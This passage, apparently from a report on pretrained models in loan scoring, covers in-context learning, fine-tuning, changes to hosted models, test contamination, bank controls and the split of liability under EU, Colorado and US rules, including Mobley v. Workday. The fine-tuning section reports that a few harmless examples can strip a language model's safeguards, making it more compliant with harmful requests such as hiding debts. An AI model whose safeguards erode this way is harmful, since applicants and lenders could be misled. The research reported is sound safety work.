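The error sum still holds if P stands for the mix of cases that the bank's example or fine-tuning loans came from. In the first three arrangements, the bank can estimate every part of the sum for the applicants it approves. It can measure test error on loans it kept back, the shift gap on newer loans, the label gap by checking records by hand, and the human gap from its officers' decisions. The integrator can measure test error and the shift gap for customers that share their outcomes. The base-model firm sees none of these outcomes,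 so it can measure error only on its own benchmarks. An officer may notice a wrong score but handles too few cases to measure any part of the sum.

### In-context learning, step by step

*In-context learning* means learning a task from the examples or instructions in a model's input. *Nested Learning* (2025) traces the term to a 2020 paper on language models by Brown and colleagues. For a loan, it works like this:

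1. The base-model firm fits the model's parameters during pretraining and then leaves them alone.
2. The bank selects, say, 200 past loans and lists each borrower's features and label.
3. For a new applicant, the vendor's software adds the applicant's features below the examples and leaves the label blank.
4. The model processes the whole input at once and estimates the probability that the blank should read "default".
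5. The software stores the score and starts again from the same parameters for the next applicant.

A conventional model computes f(x; θ), where x is the applicant and θ is the set of parameters fitted to past loans. In-context learning computes f(x, D; θ₀), where D is the set of examples and θ₀ is the same for every customer. The examples therefore act as training data, although no parameter changes.

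*Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cites work that explains the procedure, for tables, as a weighted vote among similar past cases. If the model gives three past borrowers weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the second defaulted, the applicant's score is 30%. If the bank then finds that the second borrower only paid late in a slow season and corrects the label, the score becomes 0%. One correction would matter much less with 200 examples, but the bank can now fix a label without waiting for the vendor to retrain the model.

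A bank that gives a pretrained model examples can make the same mistakes as a model's builder. Suppose 8% of borrowers default, and the bank shows the model 100 defaulters and 100 good borrowers so that it has enough defaults to learn from. If the model takes the default rate from the examples, the odds formula for a changed base rate gives an applicant with a 10% risk a score of 56%. Trying 50 sets of examples and keeping the best is a form of tuning, so the measured performance of the chosen set will be too high. Correct examples can also lower accuracy. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found this in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* by changing the inputs of examples while keeping every answer correct.

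### Language models against fitted models

On loan data, prompted language models have mostly ranked borrowers less accurately than models fitted to tabular data. *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (Datta and Prahallad, 2026) gave an LLM a few examples of credit-card customers. Its AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.79 for a random forest. The LLM caught 47% of defaulters, more than any other single model, but that figure depends on the classification threshold, and a bank could catch more with the random forest by lowering its threshold.

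Results without examples are weaker. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) reports AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.67 for three small open models and 0.73 for gradient-boosted trees. Combining the best LLM with the trees gave 0.70, worse than the trees alone. In *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026), GPT was told to act as the borrower and predict its own repayment, and its AUROC was 0.505, barely better than guessing.

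In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) looked for the cause of this failure and found that the number of columns mattered. They put whole training tables into prompts for Claude Opus 4.6 and gave it no tools. They then rewrote each dataset with one, two, four or more columns, each a random mixture of the original ones. With more columns, Claude got worse, while eight fitted methods did as well or better. From about 16 columns, Claude did no better on most datasets than always giving the most common answer. Rounding the numbers or asking for fewer predictions at a time made no difference, and Claude could find and copy an answer hidden among up to 60 columns.

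Many loan tables are wider than that, but the result may not fully apply to them. Mixing columns destroys their meaning, so Claude couldn't use general knowledge about income or debt. An agent with tools could also write code to fit a conventional model, as the AI agents in earlier experiments did, and the bank would then be relying on that model.

### Pretrained models for tables

TabPFN, the model pretrained on artificial tables, uses in-context learning on tables without turning them into text. Its first version accepted up to 1,000 rows and 100 features. The September 2026 version accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 features, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by its developer, Prior Labs.

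*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant comparison for a bank. It compares 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. TabPFN-3 had the highest average AUROC, 0.764, without tuning. The best conventional method, CatBoost, which uses gradient-boosted trees, had 0.750 with tuning.

TabPFN-3's advantage was larger when data were scarce. With 750 loans, the AUROC was 0.700 for TabPFN-3, 0.677 for CatBoost and 0.673 for logistic regression. With 30,000 loans, TabPFN-3 led CatBoost by only 0.009. When Baesens and colleagues removed defaulters until only 0.25% of borrowers defaulted, TabPFN-3's lead was 0.035. A bank starting a new type of loan therefore has more to gain from TabPFN-3 than one with a long history.

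However, TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults in all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.4 percentage points, while logistic regression was almost exactly right on average. Baesens and colleagues consider this error less important for approving loans than for managing the risk of a whole portfolio. But the bank in the loan example applies a 20% threshold to the scores, so it should still recalibrate them on its own loans first.

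These tests split the data at random, so they don't show what happens when borrowers change. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares three pretrained models with eight conventional methods on 142 datasets, some split by date and some by group, so that the test cases might come from a new hospital or country. Pretrained models were significantly better than the best conventional method on half of the datasets and at least as good on another 20%. They did worse when tested on later periods, mainly because those datasets were large. Once the analysis allowed for size, they were clearly at a disadvantage only on datasets with more than 100,000 training rows or with test cases from new groups.

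The second disadvantage matters for a vendor that pools several lenders' records and sells to a new bank. Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs, so they had little reason to exaggerate this weakness. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 has since caught up with the best conventional methods on grouped and dated datasets of up to 100,000 rows, although tuned neural networks still lead when larger datasets are included.

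Pretraining doesn't prevent accuracy losses from distribution shift. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine pretrained models on shifted data, including home-equity loans, and all nine lost accuracy, with drops in AUROC from 0.003 to 0.060. The study included no conventional models for comparison, and its unshifted test on home-equity loans had only 278 cases, so chance could move those AUROCs by about 0.06 either way. The bank still has to test any such model on its own newer loans.

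### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's parameters and continues fitting them on the bank's loans. Like ordinary fitting, it requires separate training, validation and test rows.

Adapting a pretrained model can make it more robust. Kim and colleagues adapted TabPFN on data from one US state and tested it on another, using three pairs of states. The better of their two versions raised the average score for the worst-served group from 64.2 to 76.9, and the average overall score by one point. The other version raised the worst-served group's average to 68.3, but lowered that group's score by 5.4 points for one pair. A bank therefore can't assume that a method that works on average will work on its own applicants.

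Fine-tuning a language model can also undo its safeguards. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which training on just 100 harmless examples severely weakened them. *DataShield* (2026) suggests this happens because the model becomes more likely to comply with requests of every kind, even though it can still recognise harmful ones. This matters little for a model that only outputs a risk score, but a fine-tuned assistant that talks to applicants might start explaining how to hide a debt. The base-model firm's safety tests apply only to the old parameters, so the bank or the vendor has to repeat the tests. Fine-tuning may also change the bank's legal duties.

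### Systems that keep learning in use

Some systems keep learning after release, by adjusting their parameters when outcomes arrive or by adding new cases to their examples. If the software stores officers' corrections as new labels, the officers are also producing training data. Because these systems keep changing, a test result describes only the version tested. To measure any part of the error sum, the bank has to save a dated copy of the parameters and examples and test that copy.

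Adding each loan as soon as its outcome is known makes defaults look more common than they are. Suppose the bank makes 100 loans a month and eight of each month's borrowers default. The bank learns of a default after six months, but it needs a full year to know that a borrower has not defaulted. If the system uses loans from the past 18 months, it has complete results for the oldest 600 loans, including 48 defaults. From the next 600 loans, it has only the 48 defaults. The examples therefore show 96 defaults in 648 loans, a rate of 15% instead of 8%. The bank can prevent this by adding every loan at the age of one year, whatever its outcome, but the system then reacts more slowly to a recession.

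New examples in the input may not be enough for a pretrained model to adapt when conditions change sharply. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained models to infer a mathematical curve from points in the input. The models were almost perfect on familiar kinds of curve and much worse on unfamiliar ones, even though the points fully determined the answer. The tasks were small and artificial, but the results support the researchers' warning against using in-context learning as a substitute for retraining.

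### When a hosted model changes

Many base models run on their maker's servers or a hosting company's. The host can then change a model without the bank installing anything.

An early and widely noticed study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The model's accuracy in telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved. Chen and colleagues attributed part of the fall to GPT-4 less often following instructions to reason step by step. The scores are hard to interpret because a model that always answers "composite" gets 50% on an even mix of primes and composites, so a change in its usual answer could look like a loss of mathematical ability. *ChatLog* (2023), which tracked ChatGPT daily and monthly, points out that such comparisons cover only a few fixed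 versions. A later objection is that OpenAI had openly labelled the two versions as different, so the study couldn't show that a supposedly fixed model had changed.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) raises that objection. The researchers looked for changes in models that users would expect to stay the same. Every hour, they sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly, so they compared daily averages and flagged only jumps far outside the usual range.

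Over more than four months in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes at seven of ten providers. Most were in models whose parameters are public, which users might expect to be especially stable. They found none on OpenAI's own servers, but one in a version of GPT-4o that Microsoft hosts on Azure. Two hosting companies declined to give details when asked, and two others didn't reply.

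The overall rate was 0.86 changes per model per year. If changes arrived at random at that rate, a model used by a bank would have a 58% chance of changing at least once in a year, though the rate differed greatly between providers. The method can't show what changed or whether predictions got worse. Some of the detected changes may have come from new hardware or software rather than new parameters. But monitoring one model this way costs only about 14 cents a year, so a bank could use it to decide when to run a proper test. The method works only if the host reveals the probabilities, as hosts did for 23% of the models on one large gateway.

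### Fixed versions and retirement dates

A customer can often select a model either by a dated version name, which the provider promises will keep pointing to the same model, or by a general name, which may later point to a newer one. The dated version is safer, but it is available only for a limited time.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model retires. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic recommends testing replacements well before the retirement date and warns that dates may differ on cloud platforms. OpenAI also emails affected customers, and a 2026 email reproduced in *Deprecation notice* on its developer forum gave three to six months' notice. Customers can still be unsure what is ending. In *Clarification needed*, a developer asked whether the general name "gpt-5-mini" would still work after the dated version behind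 it shut down, and which model it would then point to.

These periods are short for a lender. OpenAI's August 7, 2025 version of GPT-5 shuts down on December 11, 2026, about 16 months later. If the bank had used it from the first day, only loans made in the first four months would have reached their one-year outcome before the shutdown. The bank would have to choose a replacement knowing little about how well the old version had worked on the bank's actual applicants.

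### Why a clean test is hard to get

The bank can test a replacement model on past loans, but a held-out test is valid only if the model has never seen the answers. With a conventional model, the data scientists can check this by comparing the training and test rows. The bank can't make that comparison if the base-model firm doesn't disclose its pretraining data.

Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 20% of the test cases and is wrong about 10% of the rest. Its measured error is 8%, but its error on new cases of the same kind is 10%. The difference of two percentage points is part of the test gap in the error sum, and detecting it requires a test with fewer memorized cases.

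Garnelo and Czarnecki found direct evidence of such memory. They removed every row of one class from the prompt and asked Claude to classify rows from that class. The right label never appeared in the prompt, so a model that learns only from the prompt couldn't give it, and the eight fitted methods all scored zero. Claude recovered the labels almost perfectly for two famous public datasets and to a large extent for two more. Public loan data have the same problem, so the results on credit-card defaults may overstate how well LLMs perform.

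Many researchers don't check for contamination. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) examined five papers that tested language models on public tables and found no such checks in any of them. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) proposes a statistical test that compares how well a model and simple methods complete or recognise rows from a table. Failing to recognise a row is weaker evidence than recognising one, because memory of the table might still affect the model's predictions.

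The bank's own records are a better test because they have probably never been public, but even these can be contaminated indirectly. A language model whose pretraining text covers the COVID-19 pandemic may use that information to rate a restaurant owner who applied in 2019 as risky, which no model available in 2019 could have done. The safest test uses loans whose outcomes became known after pretraining ended.

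Models pretrained on artificial tables largely avoid the problem. Baesens and colleagues found that most of the models in their comparison were pretrained only on artificial data. Two had used some real tables, but these overlapped little with the loan datasets, and neither model was among the top performers.

### Controls the bank keeps

Even without the base-model firm's cooperation, the bank can stay on one version of the model, test every update on private data, and keep another model ready.

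To keep the version fixed, the bank should save the model's name and parameters, the in-context examples, the prompt, the threshold and the code that prepares the inputs. With in-context learning, changing the examples can matter as much as changing the parameters. Piernot notes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that companies often log what goes into and comes out of an AI service but leave out most of these details. The most reliable way to keep the version fixed is to use a model the bank can run on its own computers. Prior Labs lets customers download the main TabPFN-3.5 model under its own licence, but offers the most accurate variant only through its servers. A bank may reasonably give up a little accuracy to keep a version that nobody else can change or retire.

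The private test set should contain past loans with known outcomes that the bank never uses as examples or for fine-tuning. The contract should forbid the provider from training on them. Each time the model changes, the bank runs the old and new versions on the same loans and counts the reversed recommendations, as it would with a retrained model. If the gain doesn't justify the reversals, the bank can keep the old version until the provider retires it, and by then it will know how many applicants the change will affect. The bank should regularly add newer loans to the test set and set aside some loans that it never uses to improve its prompts.

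The fallback can be a logistic regression or the bank's simple scoring formula, running on the bank's own computers. The bank should run it in the background on live applications and set its threshold in advance, so that officers can switch to it the same day a hosted model fails, changes or is retired. If the pretrained model beats the fallback by only one or two points of AUROC, the bank can also switch while it investigates a suspicious change, without losing much predictive performance.

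## Who answers for an error

Suppose the bank refuses a loan to a self-employed tiler who would have repaid it. The vendor built the model, the bank bought it and set the threshold, and an officer followed the recommendation. Each can reasonably put some of the blame on the other two. Who should answer for the error depends on who controlled the step that went wrong, who knew about the fault, and who had a legal duty to prevent or fix it.

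### Control, knowledge and legal duty

The person who controls the source of an error, the person who notices it, and the party who must explain the decision are often different. The vendor controls the label, which counts seasonal late payers as defaulters. The first person to notice the fault may be an officer who has watched self-employed customers fall behind every winter and catch up every summer. The officer can't change the label and may not know what it is. In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires the bank to give its reasons for the refusal.

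When Equifax calculated scores from a wrong date, it controlled the server and could have tested the code. The lenders who relied on those scores had no control over the fault and probably didn't know about it, but they made the loan decisions.

Knowledge is the hardest of the three to use in a rule. If the law punishes a vendor only for faults it knew about, a vendor that never tests its model on self-employed people is safer from punishment than one that tests and finds a problem. A rule based on what the vendor should have known removes that reward for ignorance, but a court must then decide how much testing was reasonable.

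### Builders, deployers or both

The case for holding builders responsible starts with the fact that they control the label, the data and the fitting. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose 40 banks use the loan model, and checking the label against old payment histories costs $20,000. The vendor can do this once. If each bank did it separately, together they would spend $800,000 and still couldn't change the label.

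The vendor doesn't choose the threshold or the applicants, and it may never see who repays. If it had to pay for every error, it would need to monitor how its customers use the model, and they would have less reason to test it themselves.

Applicants can identify the deployer more easily than the vendor. The tiler knows which bank refused her but may never have heard of the company that supplied the model. The bank also profits from the model, can test it on its own loans, and can decline to buy it. In theory, making the bank pay for errors puts pressure on the vendor, because the bank will demand better evidence or a promise of compensation. That works only if the bank has enough bargaining power, and a small lender can hardly force a large supplier to disclose its training data.

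Dividing responsibility by share of fault follows control more closely, but it costs more to administer because somebody has to prove what each party did. That proof may cost more than the tiler lost. If a court awards her $10,000 and finds the vendor 70% at fault and the bank 30%, she may have to collect $7,000 from the vendor and $3,000 from the bank, and she loses the $7,000 if the vendor is bankrupt. Under *joint and several* liability, she can collect the full amount from either party, and they settle the shares between themselves.

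Sharing liability can also weaken the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose the vendor could spend $6,000 to prevent errors that would cost applicants $10,000. If it expects to pay half the damages, doing nothing would cost it only $5,000. A fault-based rule partly corrects this, because if the bank took reasonable care, the vendor is the only party at fault and pays the full $10,000.

The most practical arrangement is probably for the bank to answer to the applicant first and then recover the vendor's share of the cost. The applicant deals with one organisation, and whoever could have prevented the fault can still be made to pay for it. This works only if the bank can prove what the vendor did.

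### When the nearest person takes the blame

These arguments concern companies, but blame often falls on the employee who made the last decision. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares this employee to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system takes the blame for a failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the system and its makers.

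One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. A presidential commission concluded that their actions had turned a minor fault into a serious accident. It also concluded that poor training, confusing procedures and the design of the control room had contributed to those actions.

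A loan officer who sees "24%, suggest refusal" is in a similar position if the software has replaced a missing income with zero and doesn't display the inputs. Disciplining the officer would not fix the software.

The reply is that professionals have to stay accountable for their judgement. If officers could excuse any refusal by pointing to the score, they would have less reason to open the file, and automation bias would probably get worse. The tiler also needs someone with the power to change the decision. If a doctor prescribes the wrong drug because a computer suggested it, we don't usually excuse the doctor when a glance at the patient's allergies would have shown the danger.

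Elish objects to blame that exceeds a person's control, so that doctor can still be at fault under this argument. Fair blame depends largely on what a competent person could have noticed with the same screen, documents and time. The bank can test this in its practice sessions. If trained officers miss a certain fault in 36 of 40 planted cases, it makes little sense to single out the officer who missed it in the tiler's file, but that officer is more responsible if they catch it in 36 of 40.

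Some laws now specify what a reviewer needs. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), "meaningful human review" requires a trained person with authority to override the decision. The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence, must not default to the system's output, and must have enough information to understand its main factors and limitations. An officer without payslips, time or permission to disagree doesn't meet that standard, and the bank is then mostly responsible for the failure. However, Colorado guarantees this review only when an applicant asks for it after a refusal, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

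### What the rules attach to each phase

Four recent sets of rules divide these duties differently: the EU's AI Act and Product Liability Directive, the Colorado act, and SR 26-2, a letter from US bank regulators.

| Rule | When and where it applies | Duties on building | Duties on use | Can the tiler claim damages under it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Credit scoring from 2 December 2027; AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 | Document and assess the system, supply instructions | Follow the instructions, oversee, monitor, keep logs | No |
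| EU Product Liability Directive | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Pay for harm from defects, including those in updates the maker controls | None, unless the user substantially modifies the product | No, because her loss is purely financial |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Decisions from 1 January 2027 | Give deployers documentation and notice of updates | Notify, explain, let people correct data, offer review | No, but older laws still apply |
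| SR 26-2 | Mainly US banks with over $30 billion in assets, since April 2026 | None on vendors | Validate and monitor vendors' models (not binding) | No |

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software used to assess people's creditworthiness. The law firm Osborne Clarke has published the current text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act calls the builder of a system a "provider" and the organisation using it a "deployer". Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as they control those data. Before first using a credit model, a bank must assess its likely effects on people's fundamental rights and send the results to the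 authorities.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for uses such as credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. A credit-scoring system sold before 2 December 2027 comes under the rules only if somebody substantially modifies it after that date. A vendor that sells the loan model in November 2027 could therefore avoid the provider's duties for years, and would have a reason to put off a major improvement.

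### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, the bank can become a provider and take on the builder's duties in three situations. The first is when it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, although a contract may allocate the duties differently. The second is when it substantially modifies such a system, and the third is when it changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. The third could apply to a bank that prompts a general-purpose language model to score loan applicants, even if the bank doesn't change any of the model's parameters.

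It is less clear whether a bank that fine-tunes the vendor's loan model becomes its provider. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026) noted that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification. Until they appear, a bank should ask the vendor and its own lawyers about this before fine-tuning.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system. It must still give the new provider documentation, a description of known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. But it owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A bank that ignores such a restriction could have to meet all of a provider's duties with almost none of the original provider's knowledge of the system.

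### Which losses product liability covers

The Product Liability Directive gives injured people a right to damages, which the AI Act does not. They need not prove that the manufacturer was careless, but they must show that the product was defective, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. Courts can presume some of these points when the evidence is too technical or the manufacturer withholds it. The directive covers software, including AI, if the manufacturer put it on the market after 9 December 2026.

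Liability depends on the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect was caused by a software update within its control, or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The maker of a remotely updated model therefore stays responsible for longer than the maker of a product that can't be updated after sale. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control also counts as a manufacturer.

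The directive allows compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and loss of data. It excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't create liability by themselves. A patient injured because a defective sepsis model failed to raise an alert might have a claim, but the tiler wouldn't have one for a refused loan.

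EU data protection law may help her more. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had contributed to a loan refusal. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that otherwise the applicant might be unable to get an explanation from anyone, because the agency wouldn't owe one and the bank wouldn't have the information. If the vendor calculates the scores on its own servers and the bank nearly always follows them, the vendor may owe the tiler an explanation directly. The law also allows claims for compensation.

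### Colorado's division of fault

From 1 January 2027, developers must give deployers a description of a model's intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of training data, known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review. They must also notify deployers of material updates within a reasonable time. Material updates include changes to parameters or default settings that the developer knows, or reasonably should know, are likely to affect performance. Public release notes are enough only if the developer tells each deployer about them directly.

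The act is inconsistent about knowledge. A firm that makes a component doesn't have a developer's duties if someone builds the component into decision-making software without the firm's *actual* knowledge. A base-model firm could therefore avoid those duties by never asking what its customers are building.

The deployer must tell applicants that it uses the technology. Within 30 days of a refusal, it must also describe the model's role and explain how to get the model's name, version and developer. Applicants can correct false facts about themselves, but the act doesn't require the deployer to correct predictions or scores. The tiler could have a wrongly recorded income fixed, but the deployer wouldn't have to fix a score that is too high because of a bad label.

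The section on liability covers only claims of unlawful discrimination under state law. In those claims, a court divides responsibility between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the model in a way the developer had intended, documented, marketed, configured or agreed to, and the output materially influenced the decision. The deployer remains liable for its own acts.

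This makes the list of intended and excluded uses in a model card legally important. If the documentation excludes business loans and the bank scores them anyway, the bank must answer for any resulting discrimination claim. The act also voids contract terms that would make one party cover the other's liability for the other's own discriminatory acts, but an exception can protect a developer whose customer used the model in an unapproved way.

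The act creates no new right to sue. Only the attorney general can enforce the documentation and notice duties, and until 2030 companies generally get 60 days to correct a violation first. Following the act or having used a model is not a defence against other laws. The act's notice and documentation rules don't apply to medical devices that the FDA oversees, so they don't cover a sepsis model regulated as a device.

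### Guidance that leaves validation with the bank

The US bank regulators' guidance cited earlier focuses on the deployer. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), which replaced guidance from 2011, makes each bank ultimately responsible for managing the risks of its models. An outside firm may validate a vendor's model, but the bank must oversee that work and fit it into its own controls. Validation generally comes before first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the bank should pay closer attention to the model's limits, for example by restricting its use.

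Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from these non-binding principles, but they may act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, and leaves the bank to choose suitable controls for them. It therefore covers a logistic regression with nine features but not a prompted language model making the same prediction, even though the language model is harder to validate.

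### Mobley v. Workday

A US lawsuit is testing whether a model's builder can be held directly liable to the people the model assesses. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and that every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday argued that employers made the decisions and that the employment discrimination laws he relied on did not cover software vendors.

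In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin let the case continue. The laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and she found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated screening and rejecting candidates to its software. A spreadsheet vendor wouldn't be an agent if an employer used the spreadsheet to filter out older applicants, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

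At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that gives employers a tool it knows rejects graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the practice to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that without a rule covering agents, apparently nobody would be liable. The EU court worried about the same kind of gap in the SCHUFA case.

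Lin dismissed the claim that Workday itself had discriminated intentionally, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects isn't the same as intending them. She kept the claims of *disparate impact*, which concern practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, regardless of intent. In June 2026 she also allowed claims under California law to proceed. Under that law, an agent is liable for its own conduct even if its customer isn't, as lawyers at Duane Morris explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

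These rulings concern whether the claims can go forward, and the court hasn't found that the software discriminated. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the latest dispute. More than 15,000 people have joined a group claim for age discrimination. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and not to allow broader class claims on race, sex, age and disability. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

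Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the applicants who joined the lawsuit. Each customer decides whether to switch the features on, and different companies built them using different data. Workday points out that applicants reported the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. But people who got the job had little reason to join the lawsuit, so the group would report mostly rejections from both kinds of employer even if the software had a large effect. Comparing the rejection rates of all applicants would be much more informative.

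The 2024 ruling interprets employment laws and doesn't bind a court hearing a credit case, but its reasoning suggests when a loan vendor might be liable. A product that recommends refusals looks more like Workday's software, while one that only applies the bank's own written criteria looks more like the spreadsheet.

### One refused loan and five possible faults

Suppose the model estimated the tiler's risk of default at 24%, above the bank's 20% threshold. Another lender then gave her the same loan, and she repaid it. Her repayment doesn't prove the first bank made a mistake, because 76 of every 100 people with a true risk of 24% repay. To show that it did, she needs evidence that without a particular fault, her score would have been below 20%, or that a competent officer would have approved her anyway.

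Investigators can look for that evidence by changing one step at a time. The results below are invented, and each row is a separate version of the story.

| Suspected fault | Test | Result | Records that would prove it | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Refit the model, counting only loans that lost money | Her score falls to 13% | Definition of the label; full payment histories | Vendor and the lenders that supplied its data |
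| Fitting | Refit with ten random seeds | Nine models score her below 20% | Training table, code, seeds, log of candidates | Vendor |
| Shift | Check outcomes for similar borrowers at the bank | 12% defaulted | Description of the training population; the bank's loan outcomes | Vendor; bank |
| Integration | Rescore her application with the correct income | Her score falls to 11% | Original application, inputs as scored, lookup log, model version | Bank, or the vendor if it hosts the software |
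| Officer | Show ten trained officers the same file and screen | Eight approve her | Screen contents, available documents, notes, time spent | Bank |

If the label caused the error, the vendor had control. In Colorado, a vendor that knew about the problem would have had to disclose it as a known limitation. If it did and the bank did nothing, much of the responsibility moves to the bank. But the attorney general would have to bring the case, and the rule on dividing fault wouldn't apply, because self-employment isn't generally a trait that discrimination law protects. The rule could apply if most of the bank's self-employed applicants belonged to one ethnic group.

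A fault in fitting is the hardest to base a claim on. The vendor controlled the choice of seed, but it may not have known that nine similar models would have approved the tiler. None of the four sets of rules specifically forbids choosing one of several equally accurate models. The bank could have asked for a comparison of such models before buying, and it would have a stronger claim against the vendor if the contract had required one.

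When shift causes an error, responsibility depends on what the vendor disclosed and when conditions changed. If the vendor hid that its data contained only forty self-employed borrowers, it is more obviously responsible. If it warned the bank, the bank accepted the risk. If a recession began last month, perhaps neither could have prevented the first errors, and the bank should answer mainly for how it responded once it had evidence. The 12% figure covers only borrowers the bank approved, so outcomes for applicants approved at random would be better evidence.

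The integration fault gives the tiler her clearest remedy. The bank's software recorded her income as zero, a factual error that she can have corrected in Colorado before asking for a human review. Under the AI Act, a bank that controls the input data must ensure the data are suitable. If the vendor hosts the software and its update broke the lookup, the vendor had control, but the bank still has to deal with the tiler.

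If eight of ten officers would have approved her, perhaps because her file had a signed contract for a year's work, the bank should answer for its officer's decision. It should then check whether the officer had as much time as the ten in the test had. If only one of the ten would have approved her, blaming the officer would create the kind of crumple zone Elish describes.

Two faults can also combine. Suppose the tiler's correct score is 13%, but the label adds 5 points and a wrong income adds 6, for a score of 24%. Correcting either fault alone would bring her below the threshold, so each party can truthfully say she would have got the loan without the other's mistake. Now suppose each fault adds 10 points, for a score of 33%. Correcting only one would leave her at 23%, still above the threshold, so each party can say its own mistake made no difference. The Shapley value assigns half the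 responsibility to each fault in both cases. A court would also consider how careless each party had been, which the Shapley value doesn't measure.

### Getting hold of the proof

The tiler has almost none of these records, and *Mobley* shows how hard they can be to get even in a large lawsuit. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe a May 2026 ruling in the case. The plaintiffs wanted the results of Workday's own bias tests, but the court held that the results were confidential legal communications because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice.

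The plaintiffs also wanted data on the people who had applied to Workday's customers. The court refused because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that Workday had legal control of the data. Some customers, meanwhile, had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. According to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026), the result depended almost entirely on the contracts, which made each customer the owner of its data. The firm advises employers to negotiate access to their applicants' scores and the results of bias tests, and to agree in advance on what the vendor must do in a lawsuit.

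Required retention periods can also be too short. The AI Act generally requires deployers to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but a loan's label isn't known for a year. Financial institutions must instead keep the logs with their other regulatory documentation, for which other rules may set a longer period. Colorado requires deployers to keep compliance records for at least three years after a decision. Developers must keep each record for at least three years after it is created, so a vendor might lawfully discard some early records while banks are still using the model.

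The bank's contract should therefore require the vendor to keep the training table, the label definition, the code and seeds, and the log of candidates for as long as anyone can challenge a decision made with that version. If the vendor won't give these to the bank, it could deposit them with an independent firm that can run the tests when a dispute arises. The bank should keep its monitoring log, the original application, the threshold and a copy of what the officer saw for the same period. If either set of records is missing, nobody may be able to show whether the tiler was refused because of the label or a blank income field.
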